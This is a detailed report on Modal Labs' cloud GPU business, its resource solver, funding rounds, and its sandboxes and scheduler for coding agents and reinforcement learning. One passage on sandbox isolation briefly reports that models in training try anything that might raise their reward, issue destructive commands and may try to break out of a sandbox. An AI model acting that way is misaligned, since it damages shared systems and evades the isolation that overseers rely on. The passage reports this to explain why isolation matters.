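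Using several clouds lets Modal pool supply as well as demand. If one provider runs out of a GPU, another may still have it. Modal can also use distant regions. An image model may take a second or two to answer a request, and sending the request halfway around the world adds little to that delay. Some jobs run well on older GPUs, which companies that train large models no longer want.

None of this gets a machine to a customer within seconds, so Modal still needs its buffer of idle GPUs. When a customer suddenly asks for a hundred containers, Modal runs them on the idle GPUs while it orders new machines to refill the buffer.

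The slower new machines arrive, the larger the buffer has to be. If demand is rising by five GPUs a minute and a new machine takes two minutes to start, customers will take ten GPUs from the buffer before the first replacement is ready. If it takes five minutes, they will take 25. Belotti and Chang (2025) report in *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy* that the fastest cloud starts a machine with Modal's software in just under two minutes on average, while some smaller GPU clouds need more than five even with their own standard software.

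The buffer also limits Modal's own utilization. With 100 GPUs in use and 12 in the buffer, utilization can't be higher than 100/112, or 89%. Frye and colleagues consider this a reasonable tradeoff, since a system with no slack can't absorb a fault.

### The resource solver

Modal decides which machines to rent with software it calls the resource solver. Weld and Sharif (2025), in *Linear Programming for Fun and Profit*, explain that it treats the decision as a linear program, a type of problem in which someone wants to minimize or maximize a sum while respecting certain limits. A simple version, with one kind of GPU and eight GPUs in every machine, looks like this:

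- Choose how many machines xᵢ to rent of each type i.
- Minimize the total cost, c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ, where cᵢ is the hourly price of a machine of type i.
- Supply enough GPUs: 8 × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) ≥ D + B, where D is the number that customers are asking for and B is the buffer.
- Stay within what each cloud can deliver: 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ Lᵢ.

Suppose customers want 100 GPUs and Modal wants a buffer of 12. It needs 112 GPUs, which is 14 machines with eight GPUs each. Cloud A can supply up to five machines at $16 an hour each, and cloud B up to 20 at $20. (These prices are invented.) Modal should rent all five from A and the other nine from B, for 5 × $16 + 9 × $20 = $260 an hour.

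The solver finds this answer with the simplex method, an algorithm from the 1940s. Every possible combination of machines is a point on a graph, with the number from A on one axis and the number from B on the other. The limits cut out a region of allowed points with straight edges. Because the cost is a plain sum, a cheapest point always lies at one of the region's corners, so the algorithm can move from corner to corner and ignore everything in between. In this case there are only four:

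| Machines from A | Machines from B | GPUs supplied | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 112 | $280 |
| 5 | 9 | 112 | $260 |
| 0 | 20 | 160 | $400 |
| 5 | 20 | 200 | $480 |

The solver then compares the best corner with the machines Modal already has. If four machines from A and eight from B are running, it orders one more from each.

A programmer could solve this small case without linear programming, by using the cheapest cloud first and moving to the next when it runs out. That stops working once customers have different requirements. Suppose that 24 of the 112 GPUs have to be in Europe, and only cloud A has machines there. A program that first places the 88 GPUs that can be anywhere would use all five of A's machines, because A is cheapest, and leave none for Europe. The linear program includes all the requirements in one calculation and reserves three of A's machines for Europe.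 The total cost is still $260.

Modal's real problem has many such requirements, and prices change by the minute. In 2025, customers could choose from seven kinds of GPU or list several in order of preference. Their jobs also need particular amounts of memory and ordinary processing power. Jobs that need no GPU can run on a GPU machine's spare processors, so renting one more GPU machine sometimes saves Modal from renting a separate machine for them.

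Clouds also don't always have the machines they advertise. When a request for a machine fails, Modal records how many it got from that cloud and uses that number as the new limit, so the solver doesn't keep requesting machines the cloud doesn't have. In the example, if cloud A had only three machines, the solver would take 11 from B the next time, and the cost would rise to $268 an hour.

Too many choices can make the solver slow. The simplex method is usually fast, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Weld and Sharif say that some of Modal's calculations took several minutes and others never finished. The team began to discard unpromising machine types and impossible requests before running the solver, which cut the time to fractions of a second. Modal sometimes pays slightly more than it has to as a result, but customers get their GPUs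 sooner.

The mathematics may include another shortcut. In October 2024 Modal described solving a mixed-integer program every minute, which is a linear program in which some of the answers must be whole numbers. The 2025 description is of an ordinary linear program, which is easier to solve but may give a fractional answer. If customers wanted 101 GPUs instead of 100, the cheapest answer would be 14.125 machines, and Modal would have to rent 15.

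The solver's best-known bargain involved the H200, a newer and better Nvidia GPU than the H100. In early 2025 Modal was able to rent hundreds of H200s for 20% less than the usual price of an H100, the same gap as between clouds A and B in the example. Weld and Sharif say the solver saves millions of dollars a year, but they don't say compared with what. Modal might save part of that without a solver, since any sensible company would choose the cheaper of two clouds.

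### GPUs that fail

By December 2025 Modal had run well over 20,000 GPUs at once and had started more than four million cloud machines in about two years. Renting 20,000 GPUs all year at $3 an hour would cost about $526 million, several times Modal's revenue at the time, so the GPU count was probably a peak, and many of the GPUs were probably cheaper models than the H100.

Running so many machines showed that GPUs sold under the same name can differ a lot. Belotti and Chang compare the four largest clouds Modal used (Amazon's, Google's, Microsoft's and Oracle's) but call them A, B, C and D to hide which is which. These letters are unrelated to the clouds in the example above. On cloud A, H100s performed 50% worse at generating images than on C and D. Cloud C let its H100s overheat for several months in 2025, and some reached 94 °C, at which they run at about half their peak speed. Cloud B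 had by far the most critical errors per GPU.

Some of the differences come from hardware design. Nvidia makes one version of the H100, called SXM, that plugs into a special board and another that plugs into an ordinary expansion slot. In Modal's test, the SXM version did 678 trillion operations a second and the other did 405 trillion, or 40% fewer. For heavy arithmetic, a machine with the slower version at $16 an hour would therefore be a worse deal than one with the faster version at $20.

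Modal therefore keeps a list of adjusted prices, with a penalty added for machine types or regions that have caused trouble. If the solver uses this list, it will avoid an unreliable machine unless the discount is large enough to make up for the problems.

In *Keeping 20k GPUs healthy* (2026), a thread that the user jxmorris12 started on the discussion site Hacker News, either Belotti or Chang gave figures for how often GPUs fail. An A100, the generation before the H100, runs for 65 days on average before a critical error, which forces the operator to restart both the program and the GPU. An H100 runs for 50 days. Only a minority of these errors come from permanently damaged hardware.

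At that rate, 20,000 H100s would produce about 400 critical errors a day. Few customers with short jobs would notice, since the chance of an error during five minutes on one GPU is about 1 in 14,000. A training job that uses eight H100s for a week has about a two-thirds chance of at least one error. Another user in the thread, who had trained models on 16 A100s in Google's cloud, found it hard to keep them running for more than a few days. That matches the figure of 65 days, which for 16 GPUs means one error every four days. But this user blamed much of the trouble on software, and saw far fewer failures after switching to Nvidia's software package.

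Hoffman and Smith (2026), engineers at Nvidia, describe similar conditions in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*. They say that anyone with more than 10,000 GPUs should expect failures every day, and that the large clouds' machines are less uniform than their marketing suggests.

A thorough check of every new machine would catch more faults but keep customers waiting. Nvidia's most complete diagnostic takes about an hour, and even the quickest takes at least a minute. Modal therefore runs only a light check when a machine starts. It reads the status of the system and the GPUs, then writes data to one randomly chosen GPU and reads it back. If one of a machine's eight GPUs is bad and the status check hasn't found it, the second test will miss it seven times out of eight. Modal relies partly on the clouds, which test their machines before renting them out.

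Modal monitors each machine's error logs and temperatures while it runs, which doesn't disturb customers. Deeper tests need the whole GPU, so Modal runs them once a week on machines it keeps that long. If a GPU fails, Modal stops sending work to the entire machine, which can temporarily take seven working GPUs out of service, and either gets rid of the machine or reinstalls its software.

Belotti and Chang say that almost no faulty GPUs now reach customers, and that GPUs on Modal work 99.99% of the time. On cloud C, however, they say that about 0.1% of attempts to start using an L4 (a small inference GPU) fail, and customers' programs have to try again.

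### The seed round and the Series A

Because Modal rented its GPUs, it could grow for years on very little capital for an AI company. The venture capital firm Amplify Partners led its $7 million seed round in early 2022, according to Sacra's *Modal Labs*.

Modal let in its first users that year, mostly people the founders knew, and later admitted others from a waiting list. It opened to everyone on 10 October 2023. The same day, it announced a $16 million Series A led by Redpoint Ventures, with Amplify, Lux Capital and Definition Capital also investing (Modal, 2023). The round brought Modal's total funding to $23 million. The announcement gave no valuation.

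The press release presented Modal mainly as a tool for data teams, who had to piece together too many products. It listed generative AI as one of several uses, along with biotechnology and 3D graphics. But some early customers already had uneven demand, which suits a shared pool of GPUs. Substack, a newsletter platform, used hundreds of GPUs in parallel to transcribe podcasts. Suno, which generates music, told Modal (2023) that it expected to scale to thousands of simultaneous users.

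### The Series B and what it priced

Modal took in about $50,000 a month in early 2023. By March 2025 it was taking in $3.3 million a month, a person with direct knowledge of the figures told The Information. That is an annualized run rate of nearly $40 million. Baseten, a competitor that also runs AI models for other companies, had a run rate of $30 million that month and $50 million by the end of June.

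The Information also reported that Modal was in talks to raise about $75 million at a pre-money valuation of $1 billion, with Lux Capital as lead investor. It noted that investors were eager to back such companies despite doubts about the profit margins of firms that resell GPUs.

Modal announced the Series B on 29 September 2025. Bubna gave the amount as $87 million in the title of the announcement and "more than $80M" in the text. SiliconANGLE's *Modal Labs raises $80M to simplify cloud AI infrastructure* (2025) reported $80 million. The $87 million figure fits better with the $111 million total that Modal reported, since it had previously raised $23 million. At a post-money valuation of $1.1 billion, $87 million bought about 8% of the company. The pre-money valuation was just over $1 billion, as The Information had reported.

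Investors often compare valuations by dividing them by annualized revenue, or run rate, which gives the revenue multiple. According to Seetharaman, Modal's run rate in September 2025 was $60 million, so the multiple was about 18. Sacra estimates that the run rate had already reached $90 million in June, which would make the multiple about 12. The $60 million figure is more likely to be right, because when Modal announced in May 2026 that its run rate had passed $300 million, it described this as fivefold growth since September, which also gives about $60 million.

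Modal's run rate had therefore grown by about half in the six months before the Series B. At that pace it would have reached about $90 million by March 2026 and $135 million by September. The figures up to then gave no reason to expect a run rate of $1 billion by October 2026, though the investors who valued the company at $1.1 billion may well have hoped for faster growth.

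## Autumn 2025 to May 2026: coding agents, sandboxes and the Series C

In May 2026 Modal announced a run rate of more than $300 million, over three times the figure its growth before the Series B had implied for March. Part of the increase came from AI agents that write and run code, and from AI labs training models to do so. Both needed sandboxes, which Modal had offered for three years but which had drawn little interest at first.

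### A weekend in 2023

Early in 2023 the programmer and podcast host known as swyx wrote smol developer, one of the first coding agents, and ran it on Modal. Other customers were building code generators too, and Bernhardsson told Latent Space in 2024 that they had asked Modal for a safe way to run the generated code. Bubna built the first version of Sandboxes in a weekend. Amplify Partners, an investor in Modal, calls the weekend story true but misleading, because Modal had already spent years on the fast containers, the file system and the gVisor isolation that sandboxes rely on. Most of the new work was deciding which commands to offer programmers.

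In May 2023, Modal published its first example, which put smol developer in a loop so that the agent could run its own program and try to improve it. The models weren't good enough. Bubna recalled on Latent Space that they went off track after about ten rounds and produced nothing meaningful.

Two quiet years followed. In early 2024 Bernhardsson thought of sandboxes mostly as a "platform for platforms", which other software companies could use to run their own users' jobs on Modal. Modal opened sandboxes to everyone on 21 January 2025, after a year in beta (Modal, 2025). Quora was already using them to run code written by the chatbots on its Poe service. Researchers could also use them to run SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing real bugs. One version's 500 tasks took seven minutes when spread over hundreds of containers on Modal. Such tests could previously take hours.

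### A container that a program controls

Modal decides when to start and stop a function's containers. With a sandbox, the developer's own program makes those decisions while it is running.

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a small website in PHP. The model lists the software it needs, and the assistant's program calls `Sandbox.create()` with an image that includes PHP and the amount of memory and processing power required. The call returns a handle, which the program uses to control the sandbox. The program copies in the model's code, runs it with `exec` and reads the output. If there is an error, the program passes it to the model, then tries the model's correction in the same sandbox. Finally, it calls `terminate`. Otherwise, Modal shuts the sandbox down after five minutes by default, according to its documentation page *Sandboxes*. Developers can extend this to 24 hours.

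Two sandboxes created a second apart can have different images, sizes and lifetimes. But if the requested image is new, the user has to wait while Modal builds it, so Modal advises developers to build common images in advance.

Functions and sandboxes also differ in what they can access. A function can read passwords that its owner has stored with Modal, open the owner's storage and call other functions, because Modal assumes that the owner wrote and trusts the code. A sandbox starts with none of this access, but the owner often has to grant some of it. For example, an agent can't fix a bug in a private code repository unless it can read the repository. Isolation keeps code from escaping the sandbox, but doesn't stop it from misusing a password that the owner has put inside.

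### Ramp's coding agent

Ramp, a financial technology company, built an internal coding agent called Inspect on Modal. When an employee describes a change in Slack or on a web page, Inspect starts a sandbox to work in. Each sandbox contains the databases and other services that Ramp's engineers run on their laptops, the agent itself, a code editor for manual changes, and a web browser (Workman, 2026, *How Ramp built a full context background coding agent on Modal*). The agent can therefore run the tests, open the page it has changed, and take before-and-after screenshots.

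Installing all this at the start of each session would take minutes, so Ramp has Modal copy its code repositories every 30 minutes, install everything they depend on and save the resulting files. A new session starts from the latest saved copy and fetches only the changes made since. It starts work on the request within a few seconds, and hundreds of sessions can run at once.

Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before merging them into the company's code. InfoQ's *Ramp Builds Internal Coding Agent That Powers 30% of Engineering Pull Requests* (2026) reported that Inspect accounted for about 30% of merged pull requests in January. Workman put the share at roughly half in February, and Modal put it at 70% by May. Ramp hadn't required anyone to use the agent.

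Inspect may have done much less than 70% of the programming, because a pull request can be anything from a corrected typo to a month's work. Workman's figure also counts pull requests that Inspect started, which people may have finished. But the share more than doubled in about four months, which is hard to explain unless the agent became far more useful to Ramp's staff.

The change was even faster at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The Decoder reports that Devin's share of the company's code rose from 13% in December 2025 to 89% in May 2026. Cognition is a Modal customer, but this increase is weak evidence of how much it buys from Modal. *Devin Outposts on Modal* (Azzam, 2026) explains that most Devin sessions run in an environment that Cognition hosts and manages itself. Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, says Modal powers the company's reinforcement learning and production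 inference.

Even a heavy user of coding agents doesn't necessarily spend much on sandboxes. If Ramp ran 300 sessions around the clock with four processor cores each, the cores would cost about $170 an hour, or $1.5 million a year, at Modal's list price of $0.1419 per core per hour. Memory would cost extra, but most sessions presumably stop when people go home.

Sandbox startup speed also matters less here than Modal's marketing might suggest. Liu and Frye's *Build an AI coding platform that scales to millions of monthly sessions* describes a test of a demonstration service that writes small web apps and runs each in its own sandbox. The service went from zero to 1,000 apps in about 300 seconds. For a single app, about 90% of the time was spent waiting for the AI model to write the code, so starting the sandbox faster would barely have helped.

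### One step of reinforcement learning

AI labs need many more sandboxes than this when they train coding models. They collect programming tasks that a computer can check, such as a bug in an open-source project together with tests that pass only once someone has fixed it. A training run repeats the same step many times. With 500 tasks and 16 attempts at each, one step goes like this:

1. **Attempt.** The lab's program creates 500 × 16 = 8,000 sandboxes, each with a clean copy of the project that contains the bug. The model runs on GPUs elsewhere. It writes a command, for instance to search the code for a certain word, and the sandbox runs the command and returns the output. The model then writes the next command. If an attempt takes 40 commands, the sandboxes execute 8,000 × 40 = 320,000 of them.
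2. **Test.** When the model has finished, the program runs the project's tests on the changed code.
3. **Reward.** An attempt earns 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't.
4. **Update.** The training software compares each reward with the average for the same task. If four of the 16 attempts succeeded, the average is 0.25. The successful attempts are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. The software adjusts the model's weights to make the commands in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

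The lab then repeats the step with the updated model and 8,000 new sandboxes. A hundred steps take 800,000 sandboxes and 32 million commands.

Forty commands is a realistic number. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition trained one of its coding models and reports that long tasks often take tens or hundreds of turns.

Labs need so many attempts partly because each one yields little information. The reward comes only at the end and applies equally to all 40 commands, even if 38 of them made no difference. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that some tests pass or fail at random, which makes the reward less reliable. If all 16 attempts at a task succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task.

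The tasks don't have to involve programming. Applied Compute, a startup that trains agents for other companies, used reinforcement learning on a model that turns photographs of restaurant menus into listings for the delivery company DoorDash. Applied Compute's chief executive, Yash Patil, argues in Modal's *Scaling reinforcement learning at Applied Compute* (2026) that agents should train in the environment where they will later work. Some of the startup's sandboxes therefore imitate whole business systems such as Salesforce and Slack.

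### Do the attempts need separate sandboxes?

If two attempts shared a folder, one could delete a file that the other needed, and the lab would reward or punish the model for something it hadn't done. A model in training tries whatever might raise its reward, and Amplify Partners reports that destructive commands routinely appear in the logs. SemiAnalysis also warns that a model's unexpected behavior may use up all of a sandbox's resources.

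*SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) proposes a lighter method that doesn't need a container for every task. Each attempt gets its own terminal session and private directory, and standard Linux features hide the other attempts' files from it. This prevents most accidental interference, but the attempts share the machine's real kernel, so the method offers less protection against code that tries to break out. A lab that trains on its own machines and has nothing else on them might accept that risk, and then wouldn't need to buy sandboxes from Modal.

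Creating that many separate sandboxes is also slow. Amplify Partners said Modal created hundreds of sandboxes a second for one customer. At 500 a second, creating the 8,000 in the example would take 16 seconds. Some of the lab's GPUs may be idle during that time, and GPUs are the largest cost of this kind of training.

In its account of Applied Compute, Modal goes further and equates every millisecond of sandbox startup with a millisecond of idle GPU time. This is an exaggeration, because a GPU can work on other attempts while one waits for its sandbox. The claim is closest to the truth when thousands of sandboxes start together and no other attempts are in progress.

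Speed also matters, according to Amplify Partners, because the model may have changed by the time an attempt reaches the training software, and lessons from an older version are less useful. How much this matters probably depends on the lab. Baronio and colleagues let attempts and training overlap, and had improved their algorithm enough to ignore the delay when deciding how to divide their GPUs.

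### A hundred thousand at once

Amplify Partners says one Modal customer, which it describes only as a major AI lab, was running about 100,000 sandboxes at once for reinforcement learning and wanted to reach a million. With 16 attempts per task, 100,000 sandboxes are enough for 6,250 tasks. Bubna has also said that customers sometimes need 100,000. Both Amplify and Bubna have a stake in Modal.

At 500 a second, starting 100,000 sandboxes would take more than three minutes, and starting a million would take over half an hour. Modal rebuilt its scheduler in the summer of 2026 to start them faster.

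Such a customer could be worth far more to Modal than Ramp. Amplify Partners says that a sandbox typically uses a fraction of a core and that hundreds can fit on one machine. If each of the 100,000 sandboxes used a quarter of a core, the lab would pay about $3,500 an hour at list price, excluding memory, or $31 million over a full year. The real bill is probably lower, since a lab doesn't train every hour of the year and can negotiate a discount.

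A lab doing reinforcement learning is also difficult to serve. Bubna calls this work "insanely bursty" and thinks agents that work for users are much less so. Pooling works best when no single customer is large. If one lab suddenly asks for 100,000 sandboxes, a lull among a few hundred smaller customers won't free up enough machines. But most sandboxes need only ordinary processors, which are easier to rent at short notice than GPUs.

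### Saving and branching an agent's work

When a sandbox shuts down, Modal deletes its files, so an agent waiting overnight for a person's answer would lose its work unless its owner kept the sandbox running. Some jobs also need more than the 24 hours Modal allows. Modal offers three kinds of snapshots for these cases, described in Modal's *Snapshots*.

A filesystem snapshot saves all the files on the sandbox's own disk. Modal stores only the files that differ from the original image, and treats the snapshot as a new image that can start any number of sandboxes. Ramp uses these snapshots for its half-hourly copies. The snapshots don't include running programs, so a running database has to start again. They also leave out the agent's conversation with the model if it is stored elsewhere. Ramp stores it with Cloudflare.

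The same snapshot can start several sandboxes, so an agent can try different next steps from the same point. Suppose an agent finds the cause of a bug after 20 commands and can think of 16 ways to fix it, each of which takes another 20. Trying all of them would take 16 × 40 = 640 commands if it started from the beginning each time, but only 20 + 16 × 20 = 340 with a snapshot after the first 20. But if the agent was wrong about the cause, all 16 attempts share the mistake.

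In February 2026, *Directory Snapshots* (Storm and Workman, 2026) announced snapshots that save a single folder. A service that builds websites for its users might accumulate thousands of old projects, each saved with the operating system in use at the time. To install a security update, it would have to rebuild every one. If it saves only the project folders, it can update the operating system once and attach any project to it.

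This also lets the service keep a few identical sandboxes running in advance, with the usual programs already started. When a user returns, the service attaches that user's folder to one of them.

A memory snapshot also saves running programs, so an agent can continue from exactly where it stopped. Memory snapshots were still an alpha feature in mid-2026. They expired after seven days and didn't work with GPUs, and taking one shut down the original sandbox. Modal could restore them only on the same type of machine, which might not be available right away. For most agents, saving the files and restarting the programs was safer.

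### The Series C in two tranches

By the time Modal announced its Series C on 21 May 2026, customers had launched more than a billion sandboxes. The round raised $355 million, over three times the $111 million from all its earlier rounds. General Catalyst and Redpoint led the round, all the major existing investors took part, and Menlo, Bain Capital Ventures and Accel joined for the first time.

Modal sold the shares in two tranches, or installments. The first valued the company at $2.5 billion and the second at $4.65 billion. Only the second figure appeared in the announcement's title, although some of the $355 million was raised at the lower valuation. If both valuations are post-money, the share price rose by about 70% to 85% between the tranches, depending on how much each raised.

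The split also determines how much of the company the investors bought. Their share is between 7.6%, which $355 million would buy at a $4.65 billion valuation, and 14.2%, which it would buy at $2.5 billion.

Modal's revenue run rate rose fivefold, from $60 million in September 2025 to about $300 million eight months later, or about 22% a month. The valuation rose a little over fourfold, so it fell from about 18 times the run rate at the Series B to 15.5 times. If investors in the first tranche also paid 15.5 times the run rate, it was about $160 million at the time. With steady growth, Modal would have reached that level in late February.

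Investors valued coding agent companies at much higher multiples. Six days after Modal's announcement, Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) reported a round of more than $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation, about 53 times the company's run rate of $492 million. General Catalyst helped lead that round too, as did Lux Capital, which had led Modal's Series B.

The two companies also buy from each other. Cognition trains models on Modal, and Modal's engineers use Devin. Some of the money that venture firms put into coding startups therefore reaches Modal as revenue. If those firms invested less, Modal could lose sales and find it harder to raise money at the same time.

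### How much of the growth came from coding?

Bernhardsson attributed the growth to the boom in AI coding, and Seetharaman's headline about the round made the same connection. According to Modal's figures, sandboxes brought in more than a third of revenue in May. If the share was below 40%, sandboxes accounted for roughly $100 million to $120 million of the $300 million run rate.

The run rate had increased by $240 million since September. Sandboxes accounted for at most half of that increase, even assuming they had no revenue in September. The run rate for Modal's other products had at least tripled in those eight months, from no more than $60 million to between $180 million and $200 million.

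Sandbox revenue only partly overlaps with revenue from coding, however. Cognition also buys inference from Modal, and that spending counts as coding revenue but not sandbox revenue. Some sandboxes aren't used for coding, such as those where Applied Compute's agents practice office work. Modal hasn't published revenue by type of customer, so coding's share of the growth could be well above or below half.

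Bubna described a smaller role for coding than Bernhardsson did. He told Latent Space after the round that inference was still the biggest use of Modal, and that the company had first succeeded with customers who ran their own models for audio, video, robotics and biology. Suno, for example, was generating millions of songs a day and needed thousands of GPUs at some times and almost none at others.

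According to the Series C announcement, one reason this business grew too was that open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen had become good enough for companies to adapt with their own data and run in their products. A company that does this has to find its own GPUs.

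## June and July 2026: rebuilding the scheduler for a million sandboxes

The AI lab that wanted a million sandboxes at once needed a faster scheduler than Modal had in the spring of 2026. In April, Catanzaro (2026) wrote in *Behind the scenes of Modal sandboxes* that Modal was rethinking its design because a single scheduler becomes a bottleneck at some size. By summer, Modal had built a new system. *Scaling to 1 million concurrent sandboxes in seconds*, by Weld and Adams, describes how it works and reports a test in which it created a million sandboxes in under a minute.

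### Why Kubernetes slows down

A scheduler has to find a machine with enough free processing power and memory for each new container. By default, Kubernetes places one container at a time, and in the worst case it checks every machine for each one. Weld and Adams say a million sandboxes take many tens of thousands of machines. With 30,000 machines, the worst case is 1,000,000 × 30,000 = 30 billion checks, which would take more than eight hours at a microsecond each. Kubernetes can avoid much of this by checking only some of the machines and choosing the best of those, but the work still grows with the cluster.

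Kubernetes also keeps its records in one central database, etcd. When someone requests a container, Kubernetes writes the request to etcd. The scheduler then picks a machine, and Kubernetes writes that choice to etcd too. The machine can start the container only after both writes. Each machine also writes to etcd at regular intervals to show that it is still working. If 30,000 machines did this every ten seconds, etcd would have to handle 3,000 writes a second before anyone started a container.

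This database is strongly consistent, so every program that reads it gets the latest state. That prevents two schedulers from giving the same free space to different containers. But the copies of the database have to agree on every write, so adding more copies doesn't make writing any faster.

Kubernetes' *Considerations for large clusters* gives the limits for one cluster as 5,000 machines and 150,000 pods. A pod is the unit Kubernetes schedules, often a single container. At one sandbox per pod, a million sandboxes would need seven clusters.

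The large clouds have gone well past these limits, but only after a lot of work. AWS replaced etcd's consensus mechanism, which keeps its copies in agreement, with a system it had been developing internally for more than a decade. At Google, Massri and Różacki (2025) ran an experimental cluster of 130,000 machines and sustained 1,000 new pods a second. At that rate, creating a million pods would take about 17 minutes.

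### Modal's Postgres database

Modal had never used Kubernetes, but its first sandbox scheduler had a similar problem. When a customer requested a sandbox, Modal put the request in a queue and wrote it to a Postgres database. Several schedulers worked through the queue in parallel, and a central step kept them from allocating the same space twice. Assigning the sandbox to a worker took another write to Postgres.

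Creating a million sandboxes in a minute would have required more than 33,000 of these writes a second. Companies often split a busy database across several machines, which is called sharding, but Weld and Adams say Modal couldn't easily do this with its Postgres database.

Finished sandboxes also created a large backlog when a customer shut down many at once, because Modal ran a separate clean-up procedure for each one. The growing number of workers strained the software that rented and managed them. Modal's engineers kept fixing one bottleneck and finding another, and eventually decided that starting again would be faster.

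### Asking the worker directly

In the new system, no central database has to approve a sandbox before it starts. Creating one goes like this:

1. **Request.** The customer's program calls `Sandbox.create()`, and the request goes to one of many scheduling servers.
2. **Choice.** The server keeps a recent, approximate picture of all the workers in its own memory. It uses this to choose a worker that probably has room.
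3. **Answer.** The server contacts that worker directly. The worker knows exactly how much room it has, and accepts the sandbox or refuses it. After a refusal, the server can try another worker.
4. **Start.** The worker begins to start the sandbox, and the customer's program gets its handle back.
5. **Records.** Modal writes most of the permanent records afterwards, so the customer doesn't have to wait for them.

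Each worker regularly publishes its state to a shared stream in Redis, a fast data store. The scheduling servers read the stream to update their records of the workers. Workers also combine messages about many sandboxes into one, so most of the other traffic no longer grows with every sandbox.

Modal gives up the single consistent record that Kubernetes keeps in etcd. Two scheduling servers may both list a worker as having room for one more sandbox and each send it one. The worker makes the final decision, accepting whichever arrives first and refusing the other, so it can't become overbooked.

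The pictures don't need to be very accurate. If a customer starts 16,000 sandboxes a second on 30,000 workers, each worker gets about one new sandbox every two seconds, so a picture that is a second old would be wrong by about half a sandbox per worker. If every server picked the emptiest worker, they would all choose the same one, so Modal makes the choice partly random and tries to spread the sandboxes evenly.

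A refusal adds one more exchange over the network, which is short compared with the time it takes to start a sandbox. If workers refuse a fraction r of requests, each sandbox needs an average of 1/(1 − r) attempts. With one refusal in ten, that is 1.11 attempts, and only about ten sandboxes in a million would meet five refusals in a row. With nine refusals in ten, the average rises to ten attempts. The design therefore works well only when workers have plenty of free space, and one of its engineers suspects that problems would begin at around 90% utilization.

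Because Modal writes the records later, it may not yet have a permanent record of a sandbox if a worker fails just after accepting it. This matters little in reinforcement learning, where the lab can repeat the attempt, but it would matter more to someone whose agent had just started a long job. Weld and Adams don't explain how Modal recovers from such a failure.

Modal claims that the system has no single point of failure and no practical upper limit. However, all workers still share one Redis stream, which Modal expects to be the next bottleneck. Its load tests suggest the stream can handle well over 100,000 workers. Beyond that, Modal could add more streams because the order of the messages doesn't matter. This would be much easier than dividing its old database.

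### Eight days in Miami Beach

Four engineers wrote the prototype in eight days at a rented house in Miami Beach. Making it usable took much longer, since the team had to rebuild every existing sandbox feature and all the monitoring.

The new scheduler was also fast enough to overwhelm the workers. Before a container can use the network, the worker has to change its Linux kernel's network settings, and a kernel lock lets only one program do this at a time. If each container held the lock for 50 milliseconds and 400 started together, the last would wait about 20 seconds. Some of Modal's containers took tens of seconds to start until the team changed how sandboxes set up their networks.

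### A million in under a minute

A million sandboxes in under a minute is more than 16,000 a second. Weld and Adams say the program making the requests, not the scheduler, was the main bottleneck. Scheduling took tens of milliseconds. The median time from the customer's first request to the sandbox being able to run code was less than half a second.

Some sandboxes took much longer. Weld and Adams attribute much of this long tail to sandboxes that started at the same time on the same worker and competed for its kernel and network. They call the tail "somewhat longer than we'd like" and expect to shorten it.

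Reinforcement learning is especially sensitive to slow starts because the training software compares attempts at the same task. If one sandbox in a hundred starts slowly, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including at least one slow start, and the software may have to wait for it. But an attempt with 40 commands can take minutes, so a delay of a few seconds would usually be tolerable.

The test is good evidence that the scheduler itself can handle a million sandboxes, but weaker evidence about what a lab would experience, because Weld and Adams don't say how large the sandboxes were, what they ran or how long they stayed up. A million copies of a small idle program would be much easier to host than a million different software projects running their tests, partly because the projects would need many different images.

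Modal reserves an eighth of a processor core and 128 MiB of memory for a sandbox by default. A million sandboxes of this size would reserve 125,000 cores and about 122 TiB of memory, and would cost a customer about $20,700 an hour at list price. The scheduler can only assign machines that Modal has already rented, so the number of spare machines may limit customers long before the scheduler does.

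When Weld and Adams published the result, Modal supported up to 50,000 concurrent sandboxes per customer, a twentieth of the number in the test. That limit is hard to reconcile with Catanzaro's statement that one lab was already running about 100,000 in April. The lab may have had a special arrangement, or the 100,000 may have been a loose estimate.

### The 100,000-sandbox test

ComputeSDK, a company that lets developers use many sandbox providers through one programming interface, ran an open test in June. ComputeSDK's *Scale Invitational 2026* (2026) lists six participants: Modal, E2B, Declaw, Northflank, Tensorlake and Isorun. Each had one attempt to hold 100,000 sandboxes at once.

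Designing a fair test took several tries. The founder, Garrison Snelling, first sent all the requests from one large machine and found that he was partly measuring that machine's limits. He also noticed that a provider could create and delete sandboxes so quickly that few were running at the same time. As Snelling explains in *What 100,000 concurrent sandboxes has taught us so far*, the test then measured how fast a provider could create sandboxes, not how many it could keep running.

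In the final version, about a thousand machines sent the requests, each handling up to 140 sandboxes. Each machine created its sandboxes, ran a trivial command in each one, kept them all open, and ran the command again to check that they were still running. Tensorlake's *Run sandbox in your own cloud* (2026) reports that all six providers completed the challenge.

ComputeSDK's *Sandbox milestones* gives the timings for Modal, and its pages for three rivals use the same format. The averages were:

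| Provider | Creating the sandbox | Then running the first command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isorun | 0.10 s | 0.03 s | 0.13 s |
| E2B | 0.74 s | 0.38 s | 1.12 s |
| Modal | 0.34 s | 1.38 s | 1.72 s |
| Tensorlake | 12.98 s | 0.22 s | 13.20 s |

Modal created sandboxes quickly but was the slowest of the four to run a command in them. Isorun was about 13 times as fast as Modal overall, and E2B was also faster. ComputeSDK found that 99% of Isorun's sandboxes ran their first command within a quarter of a second of being created, compared with 1.42 seconds for E2B and 3.67 seconds for Modal.

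Tensorlake's delayed requests appear to have been waiting in a queue. In ComputeSDK's results, the median time to create a Tensorlake sandbox rose from 6.5 seconds for the first 25% requested to 14.2 seconds for the last 25%. Modal's median fell from 322 to 225 milliseconds, so there was no sign of a queue.

These timings are only a rough guide. ComputeSDK warns that its only measurement free of confounding factors was whether each provider could hold 100,000 sandboxes. The providers also isolate code and prepare images differently. Catanzaro argues that some of Modal's competitors look fast in such tests because they work in a single cloud region, where they can keep images and spare machines close to the scheduler. Modal works across many regions and has to move images between them. This could explain part of the gap, but a customer who needs only one region would still get faster starts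 from those competitors.

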